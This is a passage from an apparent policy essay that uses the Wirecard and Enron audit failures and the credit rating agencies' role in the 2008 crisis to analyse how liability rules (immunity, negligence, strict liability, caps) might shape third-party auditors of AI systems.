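Wirecard reported €1.9 billion in trustee accounts, about a quarter of its total assets. Investors allege that its auditor, EY, approved its financial statements without seeing original bank statements or confirmations of the balances. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist. EY refused to approve the 2019 financial statements, talks about new credit failed, and the company filed for insolvency within days. EY could have stopped Wirecard years earlier by refusing approval.

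Germany's reform, in force since July 2021, went further on liability than Sarbanes-Oxley. Before it, an auditor of a listed company owed its client at most €4 million for a negligent audit. The new law raised the limit to €16 million for ordinary negligence and removed it for gross negligence. It also made companies change their auditor after ten years. None of this applies to the Wirecard audits. According to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, the company's insolvency administrator wants €1.5 billion from EY. To recover that much, the administrator has to show something close to intent.

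The shareholders have little to collect elsewhere. According to Deloitte Legal, they claim about €8.5 billion from Wirecard's estate, which held roughly €650 million, and in November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that they cannot share in it alongside ordinary creditors. Nearly 8,700 investors had sued for damages by early 2025 and another 19,000 had registered claims, according to a news agency report carried by MarketScreener. American investors dropped their claims against Wirecard and EY's German firm in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025).

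The German investors had hoped to settle the main questions about EY in one model case, but Bavaria's highest court refused in February 2025. The BayObLG's *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025) reasoned that such a case covers only false information given to the market, and that Wirecard, not EY, had published the audit opinions. The argument resembles that in *Janus*, although the German ruling concerns only procedure. Parliament had already changed this for later cases with the model-case law of 2024, which expressly includes audit opinions, according to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025).

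The Bundesgerichtshof upheld the Bavarian decision in October 2026, rejecting the appeals of the model plaintiff and 1,076 other investors. The investors can still sue EY individually for breaching its audit duties (Knauth, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). Their lawyers welcomed the ruling because the suspended suits can now resume, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). No court has yet decided whether EY owes investors anything. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, began in December 2022, and the verdict is expected on 14 January 2027, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Wirecard* (2026).

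The insolvency administrator has made more progress. In the 2025 judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof ordered EY to open its audit files for 2016 to 2019 and the files from the forensic investigation. The court treated an audit as a service partly for the client's benefit, so the client's right to information passed to the administrator. The claims for the 2014 and 2015 files came too late. This access removes the obstacle that Eckstein and Shapira describe, and a law on AI audits could grant it from the start.

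Regulators have punished the big audit firms without destroying them. Only four are left, and no government wants to lose another. The German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. In 2024 the Chinese authorities fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months over its audits of Evergrande, a failed property developer, after which it resumed work, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

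### What liability does to the quality of audits

The evidence cannot show whether weaker liability in the 1990s caused the Enron scandal. The 1995 act applied to every American auditor at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. It also came in the middle of a boom and just after all the major firms had become limited liability partnerships, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

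Britain offers a better test. In an ordinary partnership, all partners are liable for the firm's debts with their own savings and homes. If the firm has $50 million and loses a $150 million lawsuit, the partners owe up to $100 million personally. In a limited liability partnership, only the negligent partner's private wealth is at risk. British auditors could choose this form from 2001. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) compares 38 firms that switched with firms that did not, before and after the change.

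Lennox and Li measured quality by how often auditors gave something other than a clean opinion, and by two estimates of how far clients' reported profits departed from what their cash flows would suggest. None of the three changed significantly. Fees and market share did not change much either, but the firms that switched took on more risky public companies. One explanation is that partners had less reason to watch their colleagues but more reason to be careful themselves, and the two effects cancelled out. The firms also chose whether to switch, and larger firms with riskier clients were more likely to do so.

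Evidence from China suggests that the exposure of the person at fault matters more. Lennox and Li cite a study of Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004 in which partnerships with unlimited liability qualified their opinions more often than companies, whose owners are fully protected. From 2010 China required its audit firms to become limited liability partnerships, which put negligent auditors' own wealth at risk. *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behaviour*, by He, Pan and Tian, reports that auditors were more likely to issue modified opinions after the change. The staff of an AI auditor organized as an ordinary company are as well protected as the Chinese auditors were before it.

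Auditors' liability also differs between American states. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compared audits of financially troubled clients across states, based on whether outsiders can sue an auditor for negligence and how courts divide damages among several defendants. Auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling client might not survive if the client came from a high-liability state. The study then used two legal changes as natural experiments to test whether liability was the cause.

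Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, turned to insurance companies, which must estimate how much to set aside for future claims. They used 3,107 such estimates from 1993 to 2004, and limited the sample to private insurers operating in a single state so that it was clear which state's rules applied. They too concluded that state liability standards affect how auditors behave. Barbara Su and her co-authors found that greater litigation risk led to better audits and made it easier for clients to borrow, according to the Fox School of Business article *What happens when auditors are sued?*

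A study from the same business school points the other way. Some states rejected a rule that had limited auditors' ability to blame a careless client for a failed audit. According to the school's summary of *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hyun Jong Park and colleagues found that clients in those states then paid higher audit fees and corrected their published accounts less often. The accounts improved even though auditors bore less of the risk, probably because clients with more to lose wanted a better audit. Making a gatekeeper liable could therefore backfire if it reduces the client's own liability.

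Studies like these can show that liability changes what auditors do in ordinary cases. They provide much less evidence about rare disasters, because a sample of several thousand audits may not contain a single Enron. An auditor who fears lawsuits may also issue a warning about a client that was never going to fail. The size of awards has a practical limit too. Lennox and Li mention a 2006 estimate that an award of €200 million to €400 million could bring down one of the four big audit firms in Britain.

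### Signs that an observer could have measured

Both scandals left traces before the collapse, although an outsider could have seen only some of them.

| Warning sign | How to measure it | What happened | Who could see it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor earns more from advice than from checking | Other services as a share of the client's total fees | Enron: 52 per cent in 2000 | Anyone |
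| A long relationship | Years with the same audit firm | Andersen: 16; EY: 11 | Anyone |
| Deals with the client's own managers | Number and value of such deals in a year | Enron: more than 20 in two years | Investors, in part, from notes to the accounts |
| Assets that nobody has checked | Share of assets that the auditor confirmed directly with whoever held them | Wirecard: €1.9 billion that probably never existed | The auditor |
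| A sceptic loses the job | Reviewers removed after a client complains | Enron: one, in March 2001 | The auditor and the client |
| An objection disappears | Days from the last written objection to a clean opinion | Wirecard: seven | The auditor and the client |
| An inquiry stops early | Investigations that end without a final report | Wirecard: one, in 2018 | The auditor and the client |

The public warning signs are the least useful. Enron's split between audit and consulting fees was better than the average in the Chicago survey, so a limit strict enough to catch Enron would also have caught a large share of big American companies. The signs that separated Enron and Wirecard from other clients were in the auditors' own files. A rule for AI auditors could require them to send a regulator each written objection and, if they later approve the system, the evidence that changed their minds.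 If EY had been under this duty in 2017, the regulator would have had two warnings and a clean opinion within three weeks, and a good reason to ask for the bank statements.

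## What went wrong with credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Banks could not have sold most of the mortgage investments behind the financial crisis without a high grade, so the agencies could have stopped a sale by withholding one. Enron's investors could sue its auditor, but investors who lost money on American mortgages in 2007 and 2008 had much less hope of recovering it from the rating agencies.

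### How risky mortgages became triple-A bonds

Banks made mortgage-backed securities by pooling thousands of home loans and selling investors the right to the borrowers' payments. They divided each pool into slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, and those in the bottom tranche took the first losses.

The New York Times (2008) described one such pool, which Goldman Sachs assembled in the summer of 2006. It held $338 million of second mortgages to risky borrowers. A second mortgage is repaid only after the first, so a fall in the price of the house can wipe it out. The safest tranche was $165 million, so the other tranches would absorb about the first $173 million of losses. Moody's and S&P rated the safest tranche triple-A, the highest grade, in August 2006. Eight months later Moody's warned that it might lower the rating.

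The agency's main decision was how thick this cushion had to be. The bank sent data on the loans, which the agency generally didn't check against the borrowers' files. An analyst then used a model to estimate losses under many economic conditions. Moody's model for ordinary mortgages ran 1,250 scenarios. House prices in those scenarios rose by about 4 per cent a year on average, and the model gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall. Banks could get versions of the agencies' models and adjust a pool of loans until it just passed.

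Banks then bought lower-rated tranches from many pools and repackaged them as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The agencies typically rated about 80 per cent of a CDO triple-A, assuming that mortgages in different places would not all fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 tranches, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and its top slice is safe unless more than 30 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that the top slice is hit is less than one in 100 million. If the tranches only fail together, because of a national fall in house prices, the chance is 10 per cent.

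### Who paid, and who chose

Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) attributes the agencies' switch to charging issuers partly to the photocopier, which let investors copy reports without paying.

Charging issuers instead of investors seems to have raised ratings. Moody's made the switch a few years before S&P did, and the economists Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while S&P still charged investors. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

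An issuer could also shop for ratings. It asked several agencies for a preliminary view, hired those whose views it liked, and paid the others little or nothing. This can bias ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose 80 per cent of a pool deserves a triple-A, and three agencies estimate the share at 76, 80 and 84 per cent. The issuer will hire the third, and investors will see only the 84 per cent estimate. The harder a product is to judge, the more the estimates will differ and the larger the bias.

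Shopping also puts pressure on the agencies. Jerome Fons, a former Moody's economist, told Congress that the issuer-pays model and rating shopping deserved much of the blame, according to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*. In a Moody's email from the Senate exhibits collected by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, the sender described bankers constantly pitching to analysts and admitted that the company's focus on market share and margins put the quality of its ratings at risk.

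Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523 per cent between 1998 and 2007, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. A few investment banks brought most of the mortgage business, so an agency that annoyed one of them could lose dozens of deals. Like the hypothetical auditor with six clients instead of 200, it was poorly placed to resist pressure from customers.

### What the ratings were worth

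Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated 42,625 mortgage-backed securities triple-A, including 9,029 in 2006, or about 36 every working day. By comparison, only six private companies in the United States had a triple-A rating in early 2010, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, said that Moody's rated $869 billion of mortgage securities triple-A in 2006 and that 83 per cent of them later lost that rating (ThinkAdvisor, *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing*, 2010).

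The rating errors favoured the issuers, which the unexpected fall in house prices can't explain. The fall did surprise many people, and S&P's chief executive, Deven Sharma, told Congress that virtually no one had foreseen what was happening. But Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that the agency often made the triple-A tranche larger than its own model allowed, particularly when the model's figure was small. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments were later downgraded the most. Before April 2007, 91 per cent of the triple-A CDOs met only the agency's default standard for the next grade down.

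The mistakes did further damage when the agencies corrected them. Mass downgrades began in July 2007, and *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 Senate subcommittee report, attributes the collapse in the value of mortgage securities, and in the market for them, to those downgrades. The commission concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies, but only its six Democratic members endorsed its conclusions. The four Republicans dissented, and one dissent criticized the majority's approach as too broad, according to KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011).

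### Why the agencies had little to fear

The agencies told American courts that ratings are opinions, which the constitution protects as free speech, like newspaper editorials. Where a court agreed, an investor had to show that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Dimitrov and colleagues note that this stopped most suits before trial. The defence had worked after Enron's collapse. The agencies had rated Enron as safe enough for cautious investors until four days before its bankruptcy, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim against them in 2005, even though Andersen and the banks had to settle.

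The defence had limits. In 2009 a New York judge refused to apply it to ratings that the agencies had given only to a select group of investors, because those ratings were not addressed to the public. In Australia, where the agencies had no such constitutional protection, a court held S&P liable in 2012 to local councils that had bought a complex product S&P had rated triple-A.

The SEC had given the agencies a second protection in 1982. American securities law makes experts liable for reports that a company uses in its sale documents, and rating agencies would ordinarily have counted as experts. Rule 436(g) exempted recognized agencies, so an issuer could print an agency's rating in its prospectus without the agency's consent and without making the agency liable as an expert. Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) describes the exemption.

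At the same time, the government was creating demand for ratings. In 1975 the SEC began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from agencies it recognized. Other regulators followed. From 2001 an American bank needed $4 million of capital against $100 million of home mortgages, but only $1.6 million against the same amount of triple-A mortgage securities. Holding the securities instead of the mortgages saved the bank money even if it thought the rating was worthless. Other investors, such as many pension funds, could buy only bonds above a certain grade.

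When the law requires or rewards a gatekeeper's approval, customers may keep paying for it even if the gatekeeper does poor work. Reputation is supposed to keep gatekeepers accurate because customers stop paying for bad opinions. But a bank that needed a triple-A rating for its capital calculation had to get it from a recognized agency, however poor that agency's record. An AI law could create the same problem by giving developers a legal benefit, such as immunity from some lawsuits, whenever they hold a certificate. Developers would then buy certificates for the benefit, and certifiers could profit even if their assessments were wrong.

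The penalties for the agencies came late. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P under a 1989 law, originally aimed at bank fraud, that allows civil penalties for frauds affecting federally insured banks. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, shared between the federal government and a group of states. Moody's settled similar claims for about $864 million in January 2017 and acknowledged it had used a more lenient standard for some ratings than the one it had published. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, separately recovered $125 million from S&P and $130 million from Moody's.

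Two of the three agencies settled with the government eight to ten years after the bad ratings, for a total of about $2.2 billion. The three agencies' combined annual revenue had doubled between 2002 and 2007 to more than $6 billion, according to figures Senator Carl Levin gave the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The settlements therefore equaled a little over a third of the three agencies' 2007 revenue. An executive deciding in 2006 whether to turn away a deal had little reason to worry about a penalty that small and that far off.

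### Section 11 and the Ford bonds

Congress tried to change this in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis. Section 939G of the act repealed Rule 436(g) immediately, which exposed the agencies to liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933.

Section 11 covers public offerings for which a company files a registration statement, the document that includes the prospectus. If the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something important, buyers can sue the issuer, its directors, the officers who signed, the underwriters, and any expert, such as the auditor, who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of it. Buyers don't need to prove that anyone meant to deceive, or usually even that they read the document. Section 11 claims are therefore much easier to win than the fraud claims that most of Enron's shareholders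 had to use.

The issuer is liable no matter how careful it was. Other defendants can avoid liability by proving due diligence. An expert must show that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe its own part was true. Underwriters and directors do not have to investigate the expert's part if they had no reason to doubt it. Defendants can also reduce damages by showing that the investment lost value for another reason.

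The best-known test of the due diligence defence is *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), about a bowling alley builder that went bankrupt 17 months after selling bonds to the public. The auditor's employee spent about 20 hours reviewing events since the last accounts. He questioned the management and accepted the answers without checking them, and the judge held that this was not enough. A rating agency that relied on the bank's own loan data might well have failed the same standard if a court had applied it.

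An expert is liable under Section 11 only if it consents in writing, and the agencies refused because the risk was too large for their fees. If an agency earns $500,000 for rating a $1 billion deal, and a lawsuit over a bad rating would cost it $200 million, it loses money on average when the chance of that loss is above 0.25 per cent. It could have charged more or checked more loans, but refusing consent was much quicker.

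Ratings outside the offering documents did not create this liability, so the agencies could keep rating bonds. A company selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of the documents. A company selling asset-backed securities (bonds backed by a pool of loans, such as car loans) could not, because another SEC rule required the documents to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. The issuer needed the agency's consent to print the rating, so without that consent it couldn't lawfully sell the bonds.

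Ford's finance arm ran into this problem in the first week. It had to stop a sale of bonds backed by car loans when S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. On 22 July 2010, the day after the president signed the act, SEC staff wrote to Ford that for the next six months they would not recommend enforcement action against issuers who left ratings out. Ford then went ahead with a sale of $1.08 billion.

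The agencies kept refusing throughout the six months. In November, the SEC staff's second letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), extended the relief "pending further notice" and gave that refusal as a reason. Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(g) Repeal* reports that Tom Deutsch, who led a trade group for the industry, thanked the SEC and predicted that the whole public market would have closed in January without the extension.

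The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office urged the SEC to enforce its disclosure rule, pointing out that a staff letter doesn't change the law. The letter was still in effect in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and nine other signatories asked the SEC to withdraw it. By then, the agencies had kept an act of Congress from having its intended effect for more than eleven years by declining to sign a form.

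The agencies may have exaggerated their risk of liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's own statements, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement under Section 11 merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can be misleading if the speaker omits how little work went into it. Section 11 also would not have covered most CDOs, because banks sold them privately to large investors. But in July 2010 nobody knew how courts would treat ratings, and gatekeepers that can't estimate their liability tend to assume the worst.

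The refusal worked because the agencies were few and acted alike, and because the law made issuers depend on them. Congress had not said what should happen if no agency consented, so SEC staff had a day or so to choose between letting the market close and letting the agencies avoid liability. A law on AI auditors could force the same choice if it suddenly imposed heavy liability on the few firms able to do the work, because those firms could withdraw, as some insurers have. The drafters should decide in advance whether a developer that can't find an auditor must wait, must apply to a public body, or may release the model anyway, which would let the developer benefit if every auditor refused.

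### What liability did to the ratings

Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act did take effect. Investors suing for fraud now only had to plead that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of the security, and the SEC could punish agencies more easily. Langenbucher notes that the lower pleading standard has mattered little in practice. But the agencies may have feared it in 2010, and Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether it improved their ratings.

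The study covered 26,625 rating announcements on the bonds of non-financial American companies from January 2006 to May 2012, about 18,600 of them before the act and 8,000 after. It controlled for factors such as a company's debts, profits and share volatility. The odds of a rating below investment grade (junk) were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

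Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Before the act, a downgrade cut the price of a bond by 1.02 per cent and the company's share price by 2.46 per cent on average. Afterwards, the falls were 0.65 and 1.25 per cent. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

Dimitrov and colleagues' explanation is that an agency can get into trouble for giving a high rating to a company that then defaults, but nobody sues it for giving a low rating to a company that survives. So the agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves, and investors learned to discount the warnings. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which is where Moody's and S&P had the most valuable reputations to lose.

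The result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, average ratings rose after the act and the share of false warnings fell from 45 to 39 per cent, because the economy was recovering and companies were in better financial shape. The study also counted a junk rating as a false warning if the bond didn't default within a year, which is a harsh test because few junk bonds do. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results with a two-year limit and with a lower rating cutoff. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, so the study included no failures of the kind the act was meant to prevent. It also left out mortgage securities.

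A later study, *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2023), reached a different conclusion. It used 1,180 rating events from January 2003 to May 2014 and focused mostly on how bond prices reacted to downgrades. Prices reacted most strongly during the crisis, so a comparison that includes the crisis in the "before" period will tend to show a decline afterwards. The study therefore separated the years before the crisis from the crisis itself.

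Jankowitsch and colleagues found that downgrades of simple bonds became more informative than they had been before the crisis. They found no significant change for complex bonds, such as those of financial companies or of firms with many lines of business. They suggest that an agency weighs the cost of investigating against the profit from giving an easy rating, and that the act made research worthwhile for simple companies but not for complicated ones.

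They also found that most of the improvement came from bonds that insurance companies and mutual funds held in small amounts. Those investors still had rules tied to ratings, which gave them a reason to favor highly rated bonds whether or not the ratings were accurate. *The Game Changer* found that after the act, companies near the junk boundary were less likely to pay for a third rating, which had often served to break a tie between the first two. Reducing the regulatory rewards for ratings may therefore have done as much good as the threat of lawsuits, though the same act introduced both, so their effects are hard to separate.

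Jankowitsch and colleagues probably have the better design for judging whether ratings improved, because their baseline is cleaner. But the result for complex bonds is more relevant to AI, since a frontier model is much harder to examine than a company with one line of business. An auditor that can't afford to find out whether a model is safe may find it cheaper to add warnings to every report. Clients could be harmed too. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, estimated that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the act, compared with similar companies that had no rating.

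Too much caution is also harder to detect in AI audits than in credit ratings. A bond with a junk rating still trades, and a year later anyone can see whether the company paid its debts. If an auditor blocks a model, nobody learns whether it would have hurt anyone. Regulators could partly address this by having two auditors examine a sample of the same models without seeing each other's work, and by asking an auditor whose warnings are always more severe than the other's to explain them.

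## Setting the standard of liability

American courts exposed Andersen and the rating agencies to little liability, and when Congress exposed the agencies to heavier liability in 2010, they refused to sign the consents that would have triggered it. An AI law needs a rule between those extremes. It could grant gatekeepers immunity, make them liable only for wrongs they knew about, require reasonable care (negligence), or make them pay for every loss however careful they were (strict liability), with or without a cap.

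### One gatekeeper under five rules

Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 clients, each with an AI system ready for release. Five of the systems are unsafe and would each cause $200 million of damage. A standard check costs $1 million per client and catches three of the five. A deep check costs $4 million per client and catches four. The gatekeeper refuses to approve any system it finds unsafe, which prevents the harm.

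With no checks, the damage is $1,000 million. Standard checks for everyone cost $100 million and miss two unsafe systems, which cause $400 million in damage, for a total of $500 million. Deep checks cost $400 million and miss one, which causes $200 million in damage, for a total of $600 million. Standard checks are best for society, but the gatekeeper will pick whichever option costs it the least in checks and damages.

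| Rule (all figures in $ million) | Gatekeeper's bill, no check | Standard check | Deep check | Cost to society if it picks the smallest bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity, or liability only for what it knew | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Negligence, victims always win | 600 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Negligence, victims win one case in ten | 60 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Strict liability | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
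| Strict liability with a cap at 10 per cent of the loss | 100 | 140 | 420 | 1,000 |

The negligence figures assume that a careless gatekeeper pays only for harm that the standard check would have prevented, which is three out of five disasters. Knowledge-based liability does no better than immunity here, because a gatekeeper can avoid knowledge, and therefore liability, by not checking.

Negligence and strict liability both lead the gatekeeper to run the standard check when courts enforce them fully, but the fees differ. Under negligence, the gatekeeper can cover its costs by charging each client about $1 million. Under strict liability, it also pays $400 million for the two disasters it missed, so it has to charge each client $5 million.

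A low cap on liability removes the incentive that strict liability gives gatekeepers to run checks. The standard check costs $100 million and prevents $600 million of damage, so a gatekeeper that pays less than one sixth of each loss saves money by skipping it. Under negligence, skipping the check also saves money if victims win fewer than one case in six. If courts charged a careless gatekeeper for all five disasters, including those the check would not have prevented, the threshold would be one in ten. The more a test costs relative to the damage it prevents, the larger the share of the loss a gatekeeper must expect to pay before it will run the test. For an expensive test that detects a rare fault, that share is close to the full loss.

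Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when the gatekeeper can't cover the damages. Suppose the firm is worth $300 million and has paid its fees out to its partners by the time the victims sue. Under strict liability, it will owe $400 million even if it checked everyone, so it goes bankrupt either way and might as well save the cost of checking. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it checked everyone, so checking protects its $300 million.

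Knowledge-based liability makes more sense for suppliers that can't check at a reasonable price. A cloud provider with 100,000 customers, of whom the same five are dangerous, would have to spend $100 billion on standard checks to prevent $600 million of damage. If it's liable only for what it knows, ordinary customers pay nothing extra and it still has to act on a clear warning. *Gatekeeper Liability in Israel* (Hamdani, 2006) argued for a rule of this kind in securities law, under which everyone who knowingly helped to mislead investors would be liable. Israeli law was strict with experts whose opinions a company attached to its disclosure documents, but it ignored others who contributed without appearing in those documents.

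The best candidates for immunity are people who test systems in the public interest and don't approve anything. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for views on AI accountability, some respondents wanted to protect good-faith researchers, and perhaps some auditors, from lawsuits. Others doubted that AI companies should get similar protection, according to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). The American FRONTIER Act also contains an immunity.

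### The case for strict liability

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) makes the classic economic argument for strict liability. Drivers can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they consider both how carefully and how much they drive.

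In the example, the standard check leaves $400 million of damage, or $4 million per client on average. With the check, releasing a system worth only $3 million to its maker and users costs society $5 million on average. The maker releases it anyway under negligence, where the fee is $1 million, but not under strict liability, where the fee is $5 million.

Langenbucher also lists some practical advantages of letting victims sue. A client may not want to sue a gatekeeper that was its accomplice, but victims have no such reason to hold back. And because victims aren't parties to the contract, the gatekeeper can't negotiate away its liability to them in advance.

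### When the safe clients leave

Shavell's argument assumes that the fee reflects the harm a client is likely to do. But if a gatekeeper can't tell which clients are dangerous, the fee reflects the average expected harm, and the 95 safe clients pay for damage done by the other five. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that a higher price could therefore drive only law-abiding clients out of the market.

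Suppose 50 of the safe clients have systems worth $3 million each. They would pay $1 million for approval but not $5 million, so they leave. All five unsafe clients stay because they expect someone else to pay for the damage. With standard checks, the gatekeeper's costs are now $50 million plus $400 million, and the fee for the remaining 50 clients rises to $9 million. The deep check is now cheaper because one client in ten is unsafe, and it would lower the fee to $8 million. Either way, society has lost 50 safe products, each worth $2 million more than its check.

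If the higher fee drives out more safe clients, the market can unravel. If only the five unsafe clients were left, the fee would be $44 million even with deep checks, and the gatekeeper would know that anyone willing to pay it was dangerous. Langenbucher's summary of Hamdani includes two milder possibilities. Some honest clients may leave while the number of wrongdoers stays the same, or nothing may change, as in the example if every system were worth more than $5 million to its maker. Hamdani also accepted that more liability makes gatekeepers monitor better, so the outcome depends on the size of each effect.

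For AI, a lot depends on whether clients know that their systems are safe. A company that forges its accounts knows it, but an AI developer may not know that its system is one of the five unsafe ones. If the 50 clients who leave know no more than the gatekeeper does, they will take about half of the unsafe systems with them, and the fee will stay near $5 million. Shavell's argument then works as intended. AI developers probably fall somewhere between these two cases, because they at least know how much testing they have skipped.

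Gatekeepers can also prevent unravelling by charging risky clients more. Suppose a quick look at each client's records sorts 100 clients into a group of 80 with one unsafe system and a group of 20 with four. The gatekeeper could do standard checks on the larger group for $2 million per client and deep checks on the smaller group for $12 million per client. Safe clients in the larger group would pay far less than $5 million.

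Partnoy thinks auditors could charge a client more even when they can't prove anything is wrong. Ernst & Young had warnings about accounting at HealthSouth, an American health care company, almost a year before the fraud came out. It couldn't confirm them, but they would have been a reason to charge more. In support, Partnoy cites Ronald Dye's *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (1993), a theoretical model in which fees depend partly on what clients' investors could recover from the auditor. The model is a reason to expect such pricing, but weak evidence that it happens.

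*Platform Safety* (Hua and Spier, 2023) presents a model of online platforms in which both strict liability and negligence lead to efficient precautions if the platform charges consumers a price. Many AI products are free to users, so a gatekeeper that deals with them directly may have no price to adjust.

### Coffee and Partnoy on the cap

Partnoy and Coffee both concluded after Enron that reputation was too weak and negligence suits were too costly. They thought unlimited strict liability would be too harsh, but disagreed about where to set the limit.

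Coffee's 2004 proposal would make auditors and similar gatekeepers, but not lawyers, act as insurers against their clients' dishonesty. It would cap each gatekeeper's liability at a multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently earned from the client. Partnoy would make the gatekeeper pay a percentage of what the client paid in a settlement or judgment. Each gatekeeper would choose and publish its percentage, subject to a legal minimum, and he used 5 per cent as an illustration.

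The two formulas would have given similar results for Enron. Ten times Andersen's $52 million in annual fees is $520 million, and five per cent of the $7.2 billion that investors eventually recovered is $360 million. Both sums are several times the $72.5 million that Andersen paid, and a collapsing firm would have struggled to pay either.

Coffee had three objections to letting gatekeepers choose their own percentage. The four remaining big accounting firms would probably all settle on the minimum. Investors in a boom wouldn't care what the percentage was. Managers might prefer a low one, because a gatekeeper with little to lose is easier to talk into risky accounting. Partnoy replied that a published percentage would help smaller firms compete and that investors could understand a single number more easily than a set of accounts. He admitted that the point about managers was serious, and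 it was why he wanted a legal minimum.

He also objected to setting the penalty as a multiple of the gatekeeper's fees, because the penalty would be the same whether a client did $100 of harm or $100 million. Gatekeepers would be too careful about small frauds and not careful enough about large ones. Someone would also have to decide which fees count as revenue, and gatekeepers would try to keep the figure down. On average, the totals would be about the same as before. In a study of 1,240 American companies, ten times the average audit fee was $13 million, and counting consulting fees would have added $32 million. Securities class actions were settling for $15 million to $25 million on average.

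His last objection was that capping liability at a multiple of the fee makes it harder to charge risky clients more, because a higher fee raises the cap. If the chance of missing a disaster is 4 per cent and the multiple is ten, each extra $1 of fee adds 40 cents of expected liability, so the gatekeeper can still cover itself by charging enough. If the chance is above 10 per cent, each extra $1 of fee adds more than $1 of expected liability, and no fee is high enough to cover it until the cap exceeds the loss.

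Partnoy's point about small and large harms seems decisive for AI. An auditor that charges $100,000 to test the medical app would owe at most $1 million under Coffee's formula, even if the app did $1 billion of damage. Under Partnoy's formula it would owe $50 million. That is the better deterrent in theory, but a start-up auditor couldn't pay it.

Neither illustration is strict enough for the example, in any case. Ten times a $1 million fee is $10 million, and so is 5 per cent of a $200 million loss. The gatekeeper has to face more than $33 million per disaster before the standard check is worth doing. (Fees would rise a little to cover the new liability, but the multiple would still have to be above 20.)

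A drafter can avoid this problem by limiting liability only for gatekeepers that did the check. Suppose a gatekeeper that ran every test on an official list pays 5 per cent of any loss, and one that skipped a test pays in full. In the example, the careful gatekeeper pays $20 million for its two misses and needs a fee of only $1.2 million. Skipping the check could cost it $1,000 million. A court would have to decide whether the gatekeeper ran the tests, which is much easier than deciding whether it took reasonable care. The list could go out of date, but the 5 per cent share gives the gatekeeper some reason to look for faults that the listed tests would miss.

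### What jurors do, and what happens in the laboratory

Negligence works well in the example because the court always recognizes the standard check as good enough. Real jurors, however, see the audit only after a disaster. Kathryn Kadous, an accounting researcher, argued in *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* (1996) that courts judge auditors in hindsight and by an "ill-defined standard of care". She later tested whether better audits protect auditors from liability, and found that the consequences of an audit failure can affect how much care jurors think the auditor should have taken (*The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, 2000). Maksymov and Nelson ran four more experiments on the links between audit quality, the standard jurors set and their verdicts (*Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*,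 2017).

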